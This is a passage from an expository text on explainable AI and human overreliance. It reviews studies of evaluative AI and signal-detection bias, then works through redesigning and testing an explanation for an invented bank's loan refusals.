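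A more serious problem is that the network's own estimates determine which situations people see. If the network hasn't learned that a pedestrian in the road is dangerous, those situations won't include one, and people will have to notice the omission themselves. The Pong experiment suggests they often won't. Designers could add known failures from separate tests, though people who see a system's weaknesses first may underestimate it, as they did with the cooking videos.

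### Describing the system neutrally

If humanlike wording encourages people to see a mind in a machine, a neutral description should reduce that tendency. Jacovi and colleagues list three ways designers can deal with it: build the system to suit what people will assume, tell people what it can and can't do, or describe it as a mechanism, as an engineer would explain how planes fly.

The closest test is Dreyfuss and Raux's comparison of "Morgan" with a "black box", in which fewer people assigned every task to the black box than to Morgan. The two versions differed in more than wording, and neither explained its answers, so it is unclear how much the wording of an explanation matters. Neutral wording is also less concise, since "it expects you to default" is shorter than an account of a score and a threshold. And it may not stop people from seeing a system as intelligent, because some people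 took even unlabeled numbers as a sign of a robot's intelligence.

### Offering evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that systems are wrong to follow the usual order of recommending an option and then justifying it, because this makes people fixate on that option. Even a contrastive explanation gives only reasons why the recommended option is better than another, not reasons why the other might be right.

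Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses an option to consider and the system supplies evidence for and against it. In one example, a tool narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion down to three without ranking them. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, learns that the lesion's color and scarring support this diagnosis while its itchiness and uneven shape count against it. The idea draws on research into how experts decide. Miller cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists in which those who quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it did best.

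Miller acknowledges that this takes more mental effort than reading a recommendation, and that people might ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations. He recommends it for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to think about.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. A simple statistical model calculated how strongly each fact, such as the age of the house, counted for or against a price range:

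weight of evidence = log [P(fact | this price range) / P(fact | the other price ranges)]

A positive weight supports the price range and a negative one counts against it. Each person judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about half of them. People also stated how likely each price range was. These estimates gave a Brier score, a measure of error that is lower when people are confident only in correct answers.

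| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence on it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three price ranges, no prediction | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

People who saw evidence on every option, instead of the usual recommendation, were about 21 percentage points less likely to share the model's mistakes and about 7 points less likely to share its correct answers. They took no longer. The benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. Even if everyone who avoided a mistake found the right answer, the gain and the loss would cancel out for a model that is right about 76% of the time, and people using a more accurate model would do better with recommendations.

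Evidence can mislead people even without a recommendation. In a follow-up where people explained their choices, all the facts about one house pointed to a medium price, but the price was high. Everyone who had evidence on all three options wrongly chose "medium".

A newer study, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), found no improvement in accuracy. In it, 290 people judged whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per set, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation.

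Benk and Miller argue that accuracy hides a difference in how much evidence people require before they say yes. They measured this threshold with a formula from signal detection theory:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is how often people say yes when the theme is present, the false-alarm rate is how often they say yes when it is absent, and z converts each rate into standard deviations. A threshold c of zero means no bias toward yes or no, and a higher c means more reluctance to say yes. Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what came with them. Without recommendations, the threshold did not differ significantly from that of people who had no AI.

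The baseline was 1.16, so people were already very reluctant to say yes, and recommendations moved them slightly toward neutral. Benk and Miller call this shift a bias. It would be bad for an investigator who might accuse an innocent person, but it might be an improvement in cancer screening, where a miss can be worse than a false alarm.

Evaluative AI is therefore promising for reducing overreliance, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain. Neither experiment tested whether it helped people predict the AI better, which isn't its purpose.

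### Changing the model instead

Another option is to build a model whose strengths and errors people can anticipate without much explanation. Work by Dreyfuss and Raux and by Vafa and colleagues suggests that people would predict a model's performance better if it failed mainly on tasks people find hard. In the assembly-line game, people worked better with an AI whose errors followed a simple rule.

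In the loan example, suppose the bank stops giving its network the time of arrival and leaves the rest of the decision rule unchanged. The officer who expects approval whenever debts are below a third of income would then correctly predict the network's decision on nine of the ten test applications without any explanation, up from seven. But the bank would also approve two late-night applications that the original network refused. If such applicants do default more often, the bank would lose money.

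EluciDebug shows how keeping a system simple can make it less accurate. To avoid overwhelming people, its designers let it use only ten words at first, having checked that using up to 50 made it no more accurate. But the limit lowered accuracy considerably once the programs had more messages to learn from. By the end of the experiment, the control group's programs, still limited to ten words, had an average F1 score of 0.77 (F1 combines how many of a topic's messages a program finds with how often it is right about them, and 1 is perfect). When the researchers retrained these programs on the same messages with every word available, the average rose to 0.94.

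People who could edit EluciDebug's list of words recovered part of this loss. They ended up with about 36 words on average and an F1 score of 0.85, although they had sorted only a quarter as many messages. EluciDebug uses a simple word-counting method, so we can't infer from these numbers what a deep network would lose.

Training can also make a network easier to explain without restricting its inputs. Huang and colleagues trained theirs to act as randomly as possible when the choice of action made little difference, because an ordinary network may treat every situation as critical. They don't report how this affected driving performance.

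### Redesigning a refusal

For the applicant with debts of 15,000 who applied at 11:30 p.m., the bank's software might currently give the loan officer this explanation of the refusal: "I was mainly concerned about the applicant's debts and the time of the application."

The word "concerned" suggests a lender's judgment and might lead the officer to expect sympathy for a good employment record. The new version gives the score, 2, and the score needed for approval, 10.

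**Direction and size.** Compared with a typical applicant, the debts and the late hour each lowered the score by 10, and the income raised it by 2. The officer can now see what counted against the applicant, but may still conclude that the network refuses everyone who applies at a late hour.

**Surprises.** Most officers would expect debts to matter but not the hour, so the explanation should start with the hour. It should also mention that years in the job had no effect, because officers would expect them to matter.

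One contrast case is the same application at noon, which would have scored 12 and passed. It shows that the hour was decisive here, but it doesn't correct the belief that late applications always fail. To correct that belief, the officer needs to see a late application that passed, such as one with an income of 51,000 and debts of 12,000.

For completeness, the explanation lists all four inputs as the only ones the system uses, because people tend to assume a system knows more than it does. The comparison with a typical applicant goes behind a link to keep the explanation short.

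The result might read:

> This application was refused because it scored 2 and the minimum is 10. Applying after 10 p.m. lowered the score by 10, so the same application would have passed with 12 at noon. Late applications can still pass: one with an income of 51,000 and debts of 12,000 scored 17. The debts also lowered this applicant's score, but years in the job made no difference. The network uses only income, debts, years in the job and time of arrival. You can change any of these and predict the decision before you see it.

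The last line lets the officer look for the cutoff, or check whether ten years in the job would help. Asking the officer for a prediction first should make a wrong belief harder to overlook. This step resembles the designs by Buçinca and colleagues that made people think first.

In this invented case, the bank could print the formula. A real deep network has no short formula, and the bank would have to estimate the sizes of the effects. The contrast cases would still be exact, because the bank can run the network on the changed application. But "years in the job made no difference" might be true only of this applicant, and the bank would have to check many others before stating it as a general rule.

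### Testing the new version

The new explanation is longer and looks more informative, so officers might prefer it even if it taught them nothing. Sanchez and colleagues warn that different ways of studying mental models are hard to compare, so every group should take the same prediction test. The bank could randomly assign loan officers to four groups, which all study the same 16 applications and the network's decisions for the same length of time:

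- one sees only the decisions;
- one can also change the applications and see the new decisions;
- one gets the old explanations;
- one gets the new explanations, including the chance to change applications.

The second group is necessary because trying out changes might be enough by itself. If the fourth group did no better than the second, the new text would add nothing.

Everyone then predicts the network's decisions on 40 applications they haven't seen, without explanations. These should come from old loans, because the bank knows which of those borrowers repaid, and the network should not have trained on them. Ten should be good loans that the network approves, ten good loans it refuses, ten bad loans it approves and ten bad loans it refuses. This balance, which Hase and Bansal also used, keeps officers from scoring well just by judging whether borrowers will repay. Both the approvals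 and the refusals should include late-night applications, so that officers can't score well by assuming the network refuses all of them.

For each prediction, officers also state how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. An officer who is 85% sure on average but right only 70% of the time is overconfident by 15 points. If the new explanations raised accuracy by 2 points and confidence by 15, they would improve officers' mental models only slightly while increasing their overconfidence by 13 points.

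The researchers should specify in advance that the main comparison is between the new and old explanations. If officers' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, about 90 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

Half of the network's decisions in this test are wrong, so the results also need adjusting for how often the network is wrong in practice. After that adjustment, a gain on the test could become a loss, as with Yang and colleagues' saliency maps.

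The bank might still want the new version if it helps officers catch bad decisions. To find out, the bank should run a second round in which officers see the network's decisions on new loans and accept or overrule each one. The new version would pass if officers overruled more of the wrong decisions without overruling many more of the right ones.
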